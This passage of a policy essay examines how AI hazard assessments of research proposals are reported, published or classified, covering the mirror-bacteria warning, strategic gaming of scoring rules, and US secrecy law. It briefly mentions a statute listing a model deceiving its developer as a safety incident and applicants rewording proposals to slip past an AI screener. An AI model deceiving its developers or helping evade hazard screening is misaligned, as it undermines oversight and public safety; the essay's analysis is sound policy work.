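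Supran and colleagues also calculated a skill score, on which a perfect forecast gets 100% and a forecast no better than assuming that temperatures won't change gets 0%. The company's projections averaged 72%, plus or minus 6 percentage points. The projections NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

Meanwhile, ExxonMobil's leaders told the public for years that climate science and its models were too uncertain to rely on. The company denies misleading people about what it knew, and two of the three researchers are longstanding critics of the company. But the accuracy figures come from comparing written projections with thermometer records, so they don't depend on anyone's motives.

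Some of the company's scientists published their work in journals, so secrecy explains only part of what happened. A company can let its experts publish and still tell the public something different through its executives and advertising. The scientists' forecasts were also good. Most technical work on AI screening aims to produce better assessors, but better assessors would not have narrowed the gap between what the scientists projected and what the company said.

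AI companies would in some ways be harder to catch than ExxonMobil was. University and government scientists were making their own climate projections, so the world didn't need ExxonMobil's, but nobody outside an AI company can read its customers' chats or its plans for its own laboratories. Hazard assessments are also harder to check than climate forecasts, which anyone can compare with the rise in temperature each decade. A research hazard may never materialize even when the assessment was sound, so a company can easily dismiss an unwelcome score as a false alarm.

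### Duties to report

Existing reporting laws mostly do not cover hazard assessments held by private companies. The US policy of July 2026 works through federal research funding, so it does not require a company that only sells AI to scientists to report what those scientists ask.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to the developers of the largest models. As enacted, it gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The incidents it lists include catastrophic harm that has already happened, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. A scientist's request for help with a worrying grant application would normally fall outside the list. The European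 Union's AI Act has a similar gap. It requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but it defines these by harm that has occurred, such as a death or serious damage to health, whereas a hazard assessment is useful because it comes before the harm.

A broader duty might work like the banking model that Feldman and colleagues draw on. American banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury, and the law protects them from being sued over the reports. Under a similar rule, AI companies would no longer decide what to disclose, which would meet part of Inglesby's objection. But banks that fear penalties file huge numbers of reports on innocent customers, and AI companies would have the same incentive. Banks are also forbidden to tell customers about the reports. If lawmakers copied that rule, a scientist whom a company had wrongly flagged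 might never find out why a grant or a visa was refused.

Requiring companies to publish statistics would be much safer. Anthropic could have said how many of its 35 research efforts worried it, and how many investigations ended with no concern, without exposing anyone. Companies could report such figures every year, along with how often they passed a case to a government. Confidential reports with names could then be reserved for the few cases where human experts agree the danger is serious.

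None of this would apply to a company's private assessments of its own research unless the duty explicitly covered internal projects. California's law partly does this by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. It also protects employees who work on such risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to public safety. Employees can only report assessments they have seen, so a company could reduce the chance of a report by showing the most serious ones to very few people.

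## What publishing an assessment does

If the funder publishes its assessment of the yogurt proposal on its website, rival laboratories, vaccine makers, journalists and people who want to cause harm can all read it, and the funder can't take it back. Whether publishing is wise depends mostly on what those readers can do. No funder appears to have published AI assessments of proposals, so the evidence comes from theory and from assessments by people, especially a 2024 warning about "mirror" bacteria.

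### What readers do with it

Some readers of a published assessment will be scientists who were about to start similar work without seeing the danger. A warning can be enough to stop them, because most of them do not want to hurt anyone. An assessment of one proposal may reach two or three laboratories planning similar work, while an assessment of a whole field may reach everyone who would otherwise have entered it.

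Other readers can prepare defenses. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) found that whether this benefit outweighs the help to attackers varies greatly by field. When someone reveals a flaw in software, the maker can often write a fix within weeks and send it to every user automatically. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building, with ones that had no master key. Publishing designs for uranium centrifuges in the 1960s would have helped countries make nuclear weapons without helping anyone build better shelters against them.

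Disclosure therefore favors defense when a good fix exists, when defenders can spread it easily, and when they wouldn't have found the problem on their own. Biological risks vary on all three. A warning about a new virus is much more useful if a treatment is feasible within a reasonable time, and there is still no HIV vaccine. The paper offers arguments rather than measurements, but its comparison between fields is persuasive.

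Outsiders can also correct a published assessment. Any dairy scientist could tell the funder that people already eat these bacteria. But outsiders need the written reasons to make such corrections, just as Koblentz needed the details of Anthropic's five cases. An attacker would want those reasons too.

How much a published assessment helps an attacker depends on the attacker's skill. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not capable enough to discover it. A novice falls below the zone, and a state weapons laboratory may well be above it. AI probably lowers both edges, since a chatbot can help a less skilled person act on a technical hint and help a more skilled one discover it without the publication. Keeping an AI assessment of public papers secret protects little, because anyone with a similar model can produce something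 like it. Secrecy protects more when the assessment covers an unpublished proposal, because outsiders don't have the proposal to assess.

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish should ask what they would want the whole field to do, and ignore the common argument that publishing does no harm because another group would soon publish the same thing. This seems right, because otherwise every group can use the others as its excuse.

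Publication also damages the reputations of people whom the assessor flagged by mistake. In the earlier example with about 55 flags, publishing the list with names would put about 50 innocent groups under public suspicion to identify five dangerous projects. A later correction may not reach everyone who saw the list.

Finally, publication can start a race. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that splitting uranium could set off an explosion of unprecedented power. He told nobody at first, but when war came he confided in colleagues because he feared that Germany was working on a bomb. According to Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, this led to the start of Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later decided he had overestimated the German threat.

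Emery-Xu, Park and Trager modeled such races mathematically in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Each rival can improve its chances of winning by neglecting safety, but a disaster hurts everyone. When rivals learn how capable the others are, the risk of disaster falls if their capabilities are far apart and rises if they are close, presumably because neglecting safety a little could then decide the winner. An earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that such information only increased the risk. On either account, the detail most likely to intensify a race is how close a particular group is to success, which the holder of an assessment can often leave out while still describing the harm.

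### When publishing lowers expected harm

A simple inequality can combine these effects. Let q be the chance that the danger is real, and H the harm if it comes about. Publication lowers the chance of that harm by w, because scientists steer clear and defenders prepare. It also raises the chance by m, because of attackers and races. If the assessment is wrong, publication costs S, which covers damaged reputations and useful work that people abandon, minus whatever outsiders manage to put right. Publishing lowers expected harm when

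q × H × (w − m) > (1 − q) × S

In an example with invented numbers, a danger has a 20% chance of being real and would do 1,000 units of harm. If it is real, publishing the assessment has a 3% chance of preventing the harm and a 1% chance of causing it, a net reduction of 2 percentage points. If it is not real, publishing raises a false alarm that does 2 units of harm. The expected net harm prevented is 0.2 × 1,000 × 0.02 = 4 units, and the expected harm from a false alarm is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 units, so the holder should publish.

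The answer reverses if m rises from 1 percentage point to just above 2.2. Nobody could measure a difference that small, and two sensible experts could easily disagree by more. The other inputs can change more before the answer reverses. The harm would have to fall from 1,000 units to below 400, or the loss from a false alarm would have to rise from 2 to above 5.

If m is larger than w, no value of the other inputs can justify publication, and a larger H makes it worse. The size of a danger only raises the stakes, though people tend to treat it as an argument for either publishing or staying silent. Shevlane and Dafoe make the same point about misuse.

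With the other numbers unchanged, publication stops being worthwhile when q, the chance that the danger is real, drops below about one in eleven. A flagged proposal had that same chance of being dangerous in the example with 55 flags, so a holder with only a flag would roughly break even by publishing. Asking a few human experts to check the assessment first could raise or lower q substantially, at little risk.

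A holder should also run the calculation separately for each thing it could publish. Statistics over many assessments give attackers almost nothing and name nobody, so m and S are close to zero. The full reasoning behind the assessment of one proposal has a much larger m and may warn very few people.

Like Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, the inequality leaves out the ordinary benefits of open science. It also leaves out timing. A holder can publish later but can't withdraw an assessment once it is published, which favors some delay when the two sides are close. Delay has a downside, though, if scientists are entering the field in the meantime.

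### When several people could publish

An assessment usually has more than one holder, and any of them could release it. Bostrom and colleagues showed that this alone leads to too much disclosure, even if every holder cares only about the common good. They call the problem the unilateralist's curse. Each holder estimates the value of publishing with some error. If publishing would do harm, a single holder who overestimates its value can still publish, and the holders who judge correctly can't prevent it.

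If each of N holders has a probability p of wrongly concluding that publication is good, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In one of their examples, publishing has a true value of −1 and the holders' errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so each holder has about a 16% chance of making this mistake. The chance that somebody publishes is about 50% with four holders and 82% with ten. By this reckoning, even if everyone acts in good faith, a funder that copies a dangerous file to a university, a security agency and an AI company roughly triples the chance of a harmful release.

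The curse also works in reverse when every holder has a veto, because one pessimist can then block a warning that should have been published. A rule that requires many agencies to clear each publication would create this problem.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The holders can discuss the case, although this may require spreading the disputed information. Each can demand a larger benefit before acting alone. Under the paper's assumptions, a sole holder would publish at any estimated value above zero, but one of four holders should publish only if the estimate is at least 1. The holders can also agree to follow a majority vote or an existing institution, even if they privately disagree with it.

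History gives some reason to doubt the advice. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, on the US war in Vietnam, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues concede that past unilateral action may have done more good than harm overall, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses that concession to argue against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that earlier scholars may have been too deferential for other reasons, so that the curse partly corrected a bias in the opposite direction.

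The formula probably overstates the problem for AI assessments, because it assumes that the holders' errors are independent, and holders who read the same score and reasons will often make the same mistake. Many also have private motives for silence, as ExxonMobil did. So the curse is a good argument for sending the reasons for a truly dangerous project's score to as few people as possible, but a weak one against releasing statistics or against an employee who reveals that a company has hidden a danger.

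### When applicants know the scoring rule

A funder could also publish the instructions and threshold its assessor uses. The microbiologist could then write about "shelf life" instead of survival under drying and heat, and run the same experiment. Someone with a dangerous project could do this too, much as one of the toxin researchers in Anthropic's cases asked Claude for vague descriptions in progress reports.

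Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats it as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury chooses a rule, then the Contestant sees it and alters the input to get a better result, if that result is worth making the change. The Jury wants to classify the original input correctly, so it has to choose a rule that allows for the alterations.

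Suppose a funder has 1,000 proposals, and rewording a proposal can lower its score by at most 0.1. In their original wording, 60 dangerous proposals score 0.7 or more, and 40 of those score below 0.8. The other 940 are harmless; 100 of them score between 0.6 and 0.7, and the rest score lower. If the funder keeps its threshold secret, half the applicants learn it anyway from colleagues or past decisions, and the others submit their original text.

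| Threshold | Dangerous projects missed | Harmless projects flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, published | 40 | 0 |
| 0.6, published | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7, secret | 20 | 0 |
| 0.6, secret | 0 | 50 |

A published threshold of 0.6 makes no errors in this example, because every harmless applicant can get below it by rewording and no dangerous one can. If the funder hides the threshold, 50 harmless applicants don't know they need to reword, and they get flagged. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call this extra error the price of opacity. Here it is 50 errors in 1,000 proposals, or 5%. They derived a condition under which the price is always above zero, and they recommend transparency when it holds.

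This is an objection to the common assumption that a secret rule must be safer, but it doesn't settle the matter for hazards. The price of opacity counts every error equally, whereas a funder that fears a catastrophe might accept 50 false flags to avoid missing one dangerous project. The published 0.6 threshold also makes 100 innocent applicants reword their applications.

A more serious problem is that the example works only if there is a limit to how far rewording can lower a score. A chatbot can rewrite a proposal fifty times for almost nothing. If enough rewriting can lower any score, no threshold works, and publishing the rule only saves a dishonest applicant some time. The better remedy is to score things that an applicant can't change without changing the experiment, such as the organism, the equipment and the list of procedures. A funder could also check later whether the laboratory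 did what it described. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) treats the risk of such an audit as a tool that the theory of strategic classification has neglected.

### The mirror-life warning

The fullest real case of publishing a hazard assessment concerns mirror bacteria, which don't exist. Many biological molecules can take two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would have both reversed. People made this assessment without an AI assessor. It covered a whole direction of research, so it is more like a review of a field than a score for one proposal.

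A 1992 letter in *Science*, quoted in Smith's *Mirror Image Biology* (2025), had already pointed out that mirror life would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life. It said that anyone hoping to synthesize mirror life should consider such matters in detail before starting. Hardly anyone did, and some enthusiasts even saw mirror life's isolation from normal life as a safety feature. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts that a book by Ed Regis and the Harvard geneticist George Church proposed mirror life as a contained system that wouldn't affect other organisms.

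In February 2019, some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest daring projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favorite. Everybody there found the idea exciting, according to John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute (Ornes 2026, *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). No immunologist or infectious disease specialist attended. Chemists and biologists didn't know how far the other field had come, the chemists in making larger mirror molecules and the biologists in building cells from scratch.

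When a danger is scattered across several literatures, as this one is, an AI assessor might notice it sooner. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, similarly recommends using AI to monitor early-stage research and flag worrying trends, to help keep mirror biology within safe limits.

The new assessment began in private in February 2022, when Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, described his worries to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman consulted ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, but none could reassure him. From late 2023, a growing group of experts tried to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at Pittsburgh, was not worried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against any shape. He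 changed his mind after looking at the earlier steps of the immune response, because the cells that first detect an invader rely on receptors that are themselves left- or right-handed.

The group briefed the White House, the National Security Agency, NIH, the United Nations and several governments before publishing anything. The disclosure was far from unilateral, although the scientists who later dissented had no say in the decision.

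Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published the warning in *Science* that December, with 38 authors, and a 299-page technical report came out alongside it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A mirror bacterium could find food. Common bacteria such as *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no left or right form, and these are widespread in nature and inside animals.
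2. Immune systems might fail to stop it. In experiments, mirror proteins resist the cutting that normally lets the body recognize them, and they don't reliably trigger antibodies.
3. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect it, and many predators might be unable to digest it.
4. It could therefore spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

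They said they couldn't rule this outcome out, which is a weaker claim than calling it likely. Most had been skeptical at the start. They thought that drugs and resistant crops could protect only a fraction of what was at risk, since nobody could deploy them across the whole living world. Built-in safeguards wouldn't be enough either, because once a crippled mirror bacterium existed, someone could fairly easily remove them.

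They recommended that nobody be allowed to do research aimed at making mirror bacteria, and that funders not fund it. They also wanted to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They asked for no new limits on most work with single mirror molecules, which may make useful drugs.

#### Why they published

The group expected most of the benefit of publishing to come from warning scientists and funders. The case for publishing looks weak by the defense test alone, because the group believed that no adequate defense against mirror life existed, which puts it nearer to nuclear weapons than to software. But according to the technical report, as Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* describes it, well-intentioned research would probably lead to mirror life eventually if nobody raised serious concerns. The people who most needed the warning were colleagues,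 and some were members of the group. Kate Adamala, the first author, had shared a 2019 grant to explore the technology.

Publishing the warning gave attackers little help for the time being. The group thought that mirror life was at least a decade away and would need large investments, so almost nobody was in the Goldilocks zone. Church, who also signed the warning, was less comfortable, and said that a sufficiently mischievous person could already start from the published science. But starting is much easier than finishing, and Sebastian Oehm, another signatory, told BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) that nobody yet has the ingredients or the recipe. By contrast, the bird flu papers of 2011–12 described experiments that scientists had already done.

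That makes early publication seem right. In March 2026 the UN secretary-general's scientific advisory board concluded that continued progress could reduce the cost of mirror life and widen the range of people who might attempt it. Publishing the same warning in 2040 would help an attacker more than publishing it in 2024 did, and it would reach some scientists after they had built careers on the work. Mark Davis, a Stanford immunologist in the group, told Stanford University (2024) that thinking about mirror life now could prevent that future completely.

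#### How scientists and funders responded

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large science philanthropies announced that they wouldn't pay for research leading to a mirror microbe. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports similar assurances from several US funders. UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and the US funding ban of July 2026 covers mirror organisms. As of July 2026, nobody knew of a research group actively trying to make a mirror organism. The EU, the US and China had previously funded such projects, some as recently as 2019.

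The warning doesn't fully explain that, because building mirror bacteria was a distant prospect anyway. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) still put it ten to 30 years away in November. But without the assessment, it is hard to explain why people who had wanted to build mirror bacteria changed their minds. No race to build them seems to have begun, perhaps because they have little obvious use. By contrast, AI development intensified despite a March 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in large AI experiments, as the artist Ai Hasegawa reminded a Japanese meeting on mirror life in 2025.

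Defenders have also started to prepare. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, offers grants for studying how immune systems and antibiotics act on mirror molecules, without making mirror bacteria. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* (October 2026) proposes a way to detect mirror life with polarized light.

#### Who dissented

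After publication, critics whom the private group hadn't persuaded also spoke up. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. Several common antibiotics don't depend on handedness, so they should also work on mirror cells. Perrin expects mirror life to be a much smaller threat than drug-resistant germs. The antibiotics could save patients but would do little to protect forests. The immune evidence does count against the warning, though Adamala and colleagues claimed only that the immune response was unreliable.

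Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas said in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would compete badly and probably not survive well. He later ranked them about 382nd on a list of threats to humanity, but still wanted more study.

The most organized dissent came from Japan, where researchers developed a cell-free system for making proteins that could be an important step toward mirror life. *Mirror life at the crossroads* (Fujiwara, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) reports on two symposia there. At one, the majority saw no problem with creating mirror cells, provided that they were controllable and rigorously contained in laboratories. At the other, the evolutionary biologist Chikara Furusawa argued that mirror bacteria couldn't exchange genes with natural life and so would evolve slowly. If the first ones lacked the genes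 to make an essential nutrient, they would probably die out before regaining those genes. This is a decent argument about accidents with a weakened strain, but it doesn't cover someone deliberately restoring the genes.

Fujiwara and colleagues admit that the views may reflect who attended. Most researchers there also resisted forbidden areas once they imagined their own work inside one. Adamala and Glass's warning is somewhat more convincing because it counted against their own research. But donors who worry about catastrophic risks funded some of the early inquiry and now support the nonprofit that continues the work.

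Some of the Japanese participants' complaints concern S, the harm done by a false alarm. They cited regulations on genetically modified organisms, which proved hard to remove once in place. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, who makes mirror-image molecules, likewise thinks it is premature to call for a broad moratorium on early-stage research that might have medical benefits.

The sharpest practical dispute is over mirror versions of ribosomes, the structures in cells that assemble proteins. Zhu wants to use them to manufacture drugs more efficiently. Adamala would draw the line at making them, because the remaining steps to a living mirror cell would be fairly straightforward. Oehm argues for setting the limit well short of the final danger, so that a small breach would not be disastrous.

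The warning was meant to prevent the most obvious experiment, which is building a mirror bacterium to see what it does. But *Microbial Primer* points out in its October 2026 issue on mirror bacteria that the mismatch between bacteria and nutrients is symmetrical. Scientists can therefore grow ordinary bacteria on mirror nutrients to learn roughly how mirror bacteria would fare on ordinary ones. If ordinary bacteria do badly in such tests, Ellington's doubts will look stronger, and funders will have a reason to loosen the limits.

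## Classifying an assessment as secret

Classification is a government's legal designation of information as secret, with penalties for disclosure. An official who discloses a classified hazard assessment because they think the public ought to know may lose their job or go to prison. Classification is also much harder to undo than a funder's decision to keep an assessment private, which the funder can reverse whenever it chooses.

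US law offers three main ways to make an assessment secret: a presidential order that covers most government secrets, a statute on nuclear information, and a secrecy system for patents. There is no public sign that officials have used any of them on an AI assessment of a research project, so the evidence comes from the rules and from decades of experience with other secrets. The nearest current case concerns the hazards of AI models. In June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* set up a classified process for measuring how good the models are at hacking.

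### From a funder's score to a government secret

Most US secrets are classified under *Executive Order 13526*, which President Obama signed in 2009. It still appears to be in force. Lauren Harper treated it as the governing order in *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, September 2026), and there is no sign that it has been replaced since.

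For the funder's assessment of the yogurt proposal to become secret under this order, it would have to meet four conditions:

1. The government must own the information, control it, or have produced or commissioned it. An assessment by a federal funder's AI qualifies easily. One that a university makes for its own use normally doesn't, and neither does a flag that exists only inside Anthropic's systems.
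2. The information must belong to one of eight categories. The most relevant are scientific or technological matters relating to national security, and the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction.
3. The person classifying it must hold original classification authority, which is the power to make something secret for the first time. The president, the vice president and agency heads have it, along with officials to whom they give it. The health secretary, whose department includes NIH, has had it up to the level of Secret since 2001. An AI assessor can't hold it.
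4. That official must conclude that a leak could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. Ordinary damage makes the information Confidential, serious damage makes it Secret, and exceptionally grave damage makes it Top Secret.

The yogurt assessment would fail the fourth condition, and probably the second. A well-reasoned assessment of a project that could make a dangerous virus spread more easily might meet all four. The official would then mark it with a classification level, a brief reason and a date for release. Secrecy lasts ten years by default and normally no more than 25, though key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can stay secret for longer.

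A researcher can also start the process. Grantees who produce something they believe needs classifying must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide.

The order bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that is "not clearly related to the national security". They also may not classify anything to restrain competition, prevent embarrassment, or conceal inefficiency or error, so a funder couldn't classify an assessment merely to hide a foolish mistake by its AI. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the information must stay unclassified. But the official who wants the secrecy also judges what is "clearly related" and how much doubt is significant, and the order gives outsiders no right to enforce these limits in court.

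One decision by a senior official can satisfy the third condition for thousands of documents, so the official need not read every assessment. Under what the order calls derivative classification, the official approves a written guide to what is secret, and other staff apply it without needing original authority. According to Harper, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions in 2017 and 49 million derivative ones, or more than 800 for each original. The government has published no total since, because the agencies' data were so poor. A guide could classify as secret every assessment in which the AI scores certain pathogens above 0.7. The AI's score would then determine which files became secret, although legally a person would have made the decision.

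Classifying an assessment doesn't by itself classify the research. The proposal still belongs to the microbiologist and the university, and a microbiologist who has never seen the secret assessment can't leak it. The microbiologist could continue the work and publish it, perhaps with another funder's money, without knowing the government's reasons for thinking nobody should.

### Public facts that become secret together

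Officials can also classify a compilation of facts that are each public, but only if the combination reveals a connection that the separate facts don't show and that meets the usual conditions for classification.

This rule suits AI reviews of a field's literature unusually well, because the danger may lie in the combination of two papers. The 2,361 papers that Sharma and colleagues found with their word search form about 2.8 million possible pairs. That is too many for a committee to read, but a language model could at least pick out the worrying ones. If a federal agency used a model this way, it could classify the resulting list while every paper on it stayed online.

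The order would bind only the people who handle the government's list, not a private researcher who ran the same search. Classifying compilations made more sense as a safeguard when a skilled person needed months to combine the facts.

### Nuclear information, whoever writes it

Information about nuclear weapons doesn't have to meet the first condition. Congress carried over the strict controls of the wartime atomic bomb project into the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*. The act called the protected information Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* gives the definition from the 1954 version of the law: all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of the special nuclear material that fuels them, and on the use of that material to produce energy,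 except what the government has declassified.

The word "all" includes information that private citizens work out for themselves. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is classified from the moment it exists, without any official having to act. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* gives the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 from public sources. By their account, the government classified the work and made it illegal to distribute. Known cases are rare. FAS reported that the government had classified privately generated information under the act only once, but published a correction because current and former officials remembered other cases, including one involving a private company's research on laser fusion in the early 1970s.

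Suppose a physicist at a private laboratory asks Claude to check a fusion proposal for hazards. If Claude only flagged the proposal, it would reveal nothing about weapons design. But if Claude explained in detail how one step could improve a bomb, the explanation might be Restricted Data as soon as it appeared on the screen, even if nobody involved had ever seen a government secret. The company would also have a copy in its records.

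Sharing the explanation could then be a crime if the person sharing it intended to injure the United States or had reason to believe somebody would use it to do so. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop a disclosure in advance. Zhang and Henderson think there is a high chance that an AI company would be liable if its model revealed nuclear secrets, even if the model only combined public sources. They add that a model that anyone can download might itself be born secret, because its maker can't filter the output of downloaded copies.

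This seems too confident. A company that tries to block such answers hardly intends to injure anyone. Zhang and Henderson reply that AI companies have publicly warned about nuclear risks from their models, and that a court could treat those warnings as proof that the companies had reason to believe harm would follow. That would be perverse, since it would punish companies for publishing hazard assessments of their own products. No court appears to have decided the question.

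The companies also can't check a model's answers against a list of secrets they aren't allowed to see, so Anthropic asked the government for help. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that looks after the US nuclear arsenal, began testing Claude for dangerous nuclear knowledge in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment. The two then built a classifier for conversations about nuclear topics, which was 96% accurate in tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). That figure doesn't show how often the classifier flags harmless conversations, which matters more to a nuclear engineer with an innocent question.

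Biology has no born-secret law. If Claude writes a frightening assessment of a virus project for a private user, the text is an information hazard, but it is not classified. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider extending similar secrecy to AI research. They find an administrative precedent in the Atomic Energy Act, but argue that Congress would have to grant the authority. They also call such classification a classic prior restraint, meaning a government order that forbids speech before it happens. US courts are more hostile to prior restraints than to almost any other limit on speech.

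### The hydrogen bomb article

In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government used its nuclear secrecy power to sue to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a journalist, had written the article after interviewing scientists and Energy Department employees. The government accepted that the underlying science was public but argued that the danger came from presenting certain concepts together for the first time. It was applying much the same idea as compilation to a private citizen's writing.

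Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction, which temporarily banned publication while the case continued. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe free speech, but wrongly allowing publication could contribute to a nuclear war that would leave nobody with any rights to protect.

The ban lasted about six months. During that time, a researcher working for the defense found a report with sensitive weapons details on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. The government had declassified it by mistake. In September 1979, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer with an interest in nuclear weapons, that contained much of the same information as Morland's article. The government dropped the case, and the article came out in November.

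The case settled very little law. Warren, a trial judge, temporarily blocked one article, and his decision doesn't bind other judges. No appeals court decided whether the born-secret rule violates the First Amendment. Zhang and Henderson use the case as a guide to how courts might treat AI models, and it may be the best one available, but it is a weak basis for predicting what a judge would do in 2026.

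The injunction bound only the magazine. Other people could read the same sources, and at least one of them soon published. An injunction against one AI company would have the same weakness if other companies' models could write the same text.

### Secrecy orders on patents

Suppose the microbiologist applies for a patent on the method for drying yogurt bacteria. The patent office screens every application for security risks and, under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, can forbid the microbiologist to tell anyone about the method. This law covers the invention, while the presidential order could cover the government's reasons for worrying about it.

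Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, the commissioner of patents shows a worrying application to the defense agencies if the government has no ownership stake in the invention. If an agency notifies the commissioner that it thinks publication would harm national security, the commissioner must issue a secrecy order. If the government does have a stake, the agency concerned can trigger the order directly.

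An order lasts for up to a year. The commissioner must renew it each time the agency determines that the national interest still requires it, with no limit on renewals. Orders issued during a war or a declared national emergency continue until some months after it ends. An inventor who breaks an order risks a fine, prison and the loss of the patent (Nestor, 2026, *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*).

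The inventor can ask for the order to be lifted, and then appeal to the secretary of commerce. Nestor thinks success is unlikely, because the applicant may not know why the agency objected. The inventor can also claim compensation, but only after the patent office finds that the application would otherwise succeed. If the inventor and the agency can't agree on a full settlement, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor has to sue for the rest. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*, a 1980 House committee report, called the right to compensation "more illusory than real". Compensation is hard to get partly because an inventor who can't show the invention to customers will struggle to prove what it would have earned.

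FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces the patent office's figures, lists 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of September 2024. In the preceding 12 months, the office issued 356 new orders, almost three times as many as the year before, and lifted 40. About two-fifths of the new orders were a milder kind for technology already under export controls. The video *Your patent sucks*, an informal source, gives a later count of 6,543.

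Most of these orders cover work by the government or its contractors. Private inventors received 76 new orders in the five years to 2024, or about 15 a year, ranging from 29 in 2021 to none in 2024. According to the video, they received 18 in fiscal 2025. Few private inventors are affected, but those who are usually get no warning.

Inventors get no warning because the list of technologies that prompt a closer look is classified. Nestor describes the most recent readable version, from 1971. It includes chemical warfare agents, but also solar generators and inflatable boats, whose inventors could hardly have expected the scrutiny. People do this screening now, so it is evidence about human review. But the list works much like secret instructions to an AI assessor, which could apply it to every application in a day without anyone outside learning what was on it.

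Nestor also argues that the orders have become less effective. An inventor can publish an idea and still apply for a US patent within a year, and a 2013 reform broadened the exceptions for earlier disclosures. By the time an agency objects, foreign readers may have had the details for months.

### The directive that keeps research open

The main policy favoring openness is National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan signed in September 1985. It covers federally funded fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Under the directive, the products of this research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the government must use classification, and agencies should decide whether it is needed before they award funding.

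A funder that is nervous about the yogurt project therefore can't label the results "sensitive" and tell the microbiologist to keep them quiet. It has to either meet the conditions for classification or leave the results unrestricted. When a federal advisory board wanted details removed from the bird flu papers in 2011, the government asked the authors and journals to leave them out but didn't order them to.

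George W. Bush's administration reaffirmed the directive in November 2001, when fears of biological terrorism were at their height, so it has some staying power. But its protection has large gaps:

- It makes an exception for restrictions in federal statutes, so the Atomic Energy Act and the Invention Secrecy Act still apply.
- Privately funded research falls outside it.
- A president can change or ignore it without Congress. The gain-of-function policy of July 2026 bans funding for some kinds of unclassified research, which is hard to square with the directive's promise of no restrictions on how scientists conduct such work.
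- It protects what researchers find, and doesn't require the government to publish its own opinion of how dangerous the research is.

The last gap matters most for hazard assessments. An agency could comply fully with NSDD-189 and let the microbiologist publish everything, yet still classify the file explaining its concerns about the work.

### What secrecy costs

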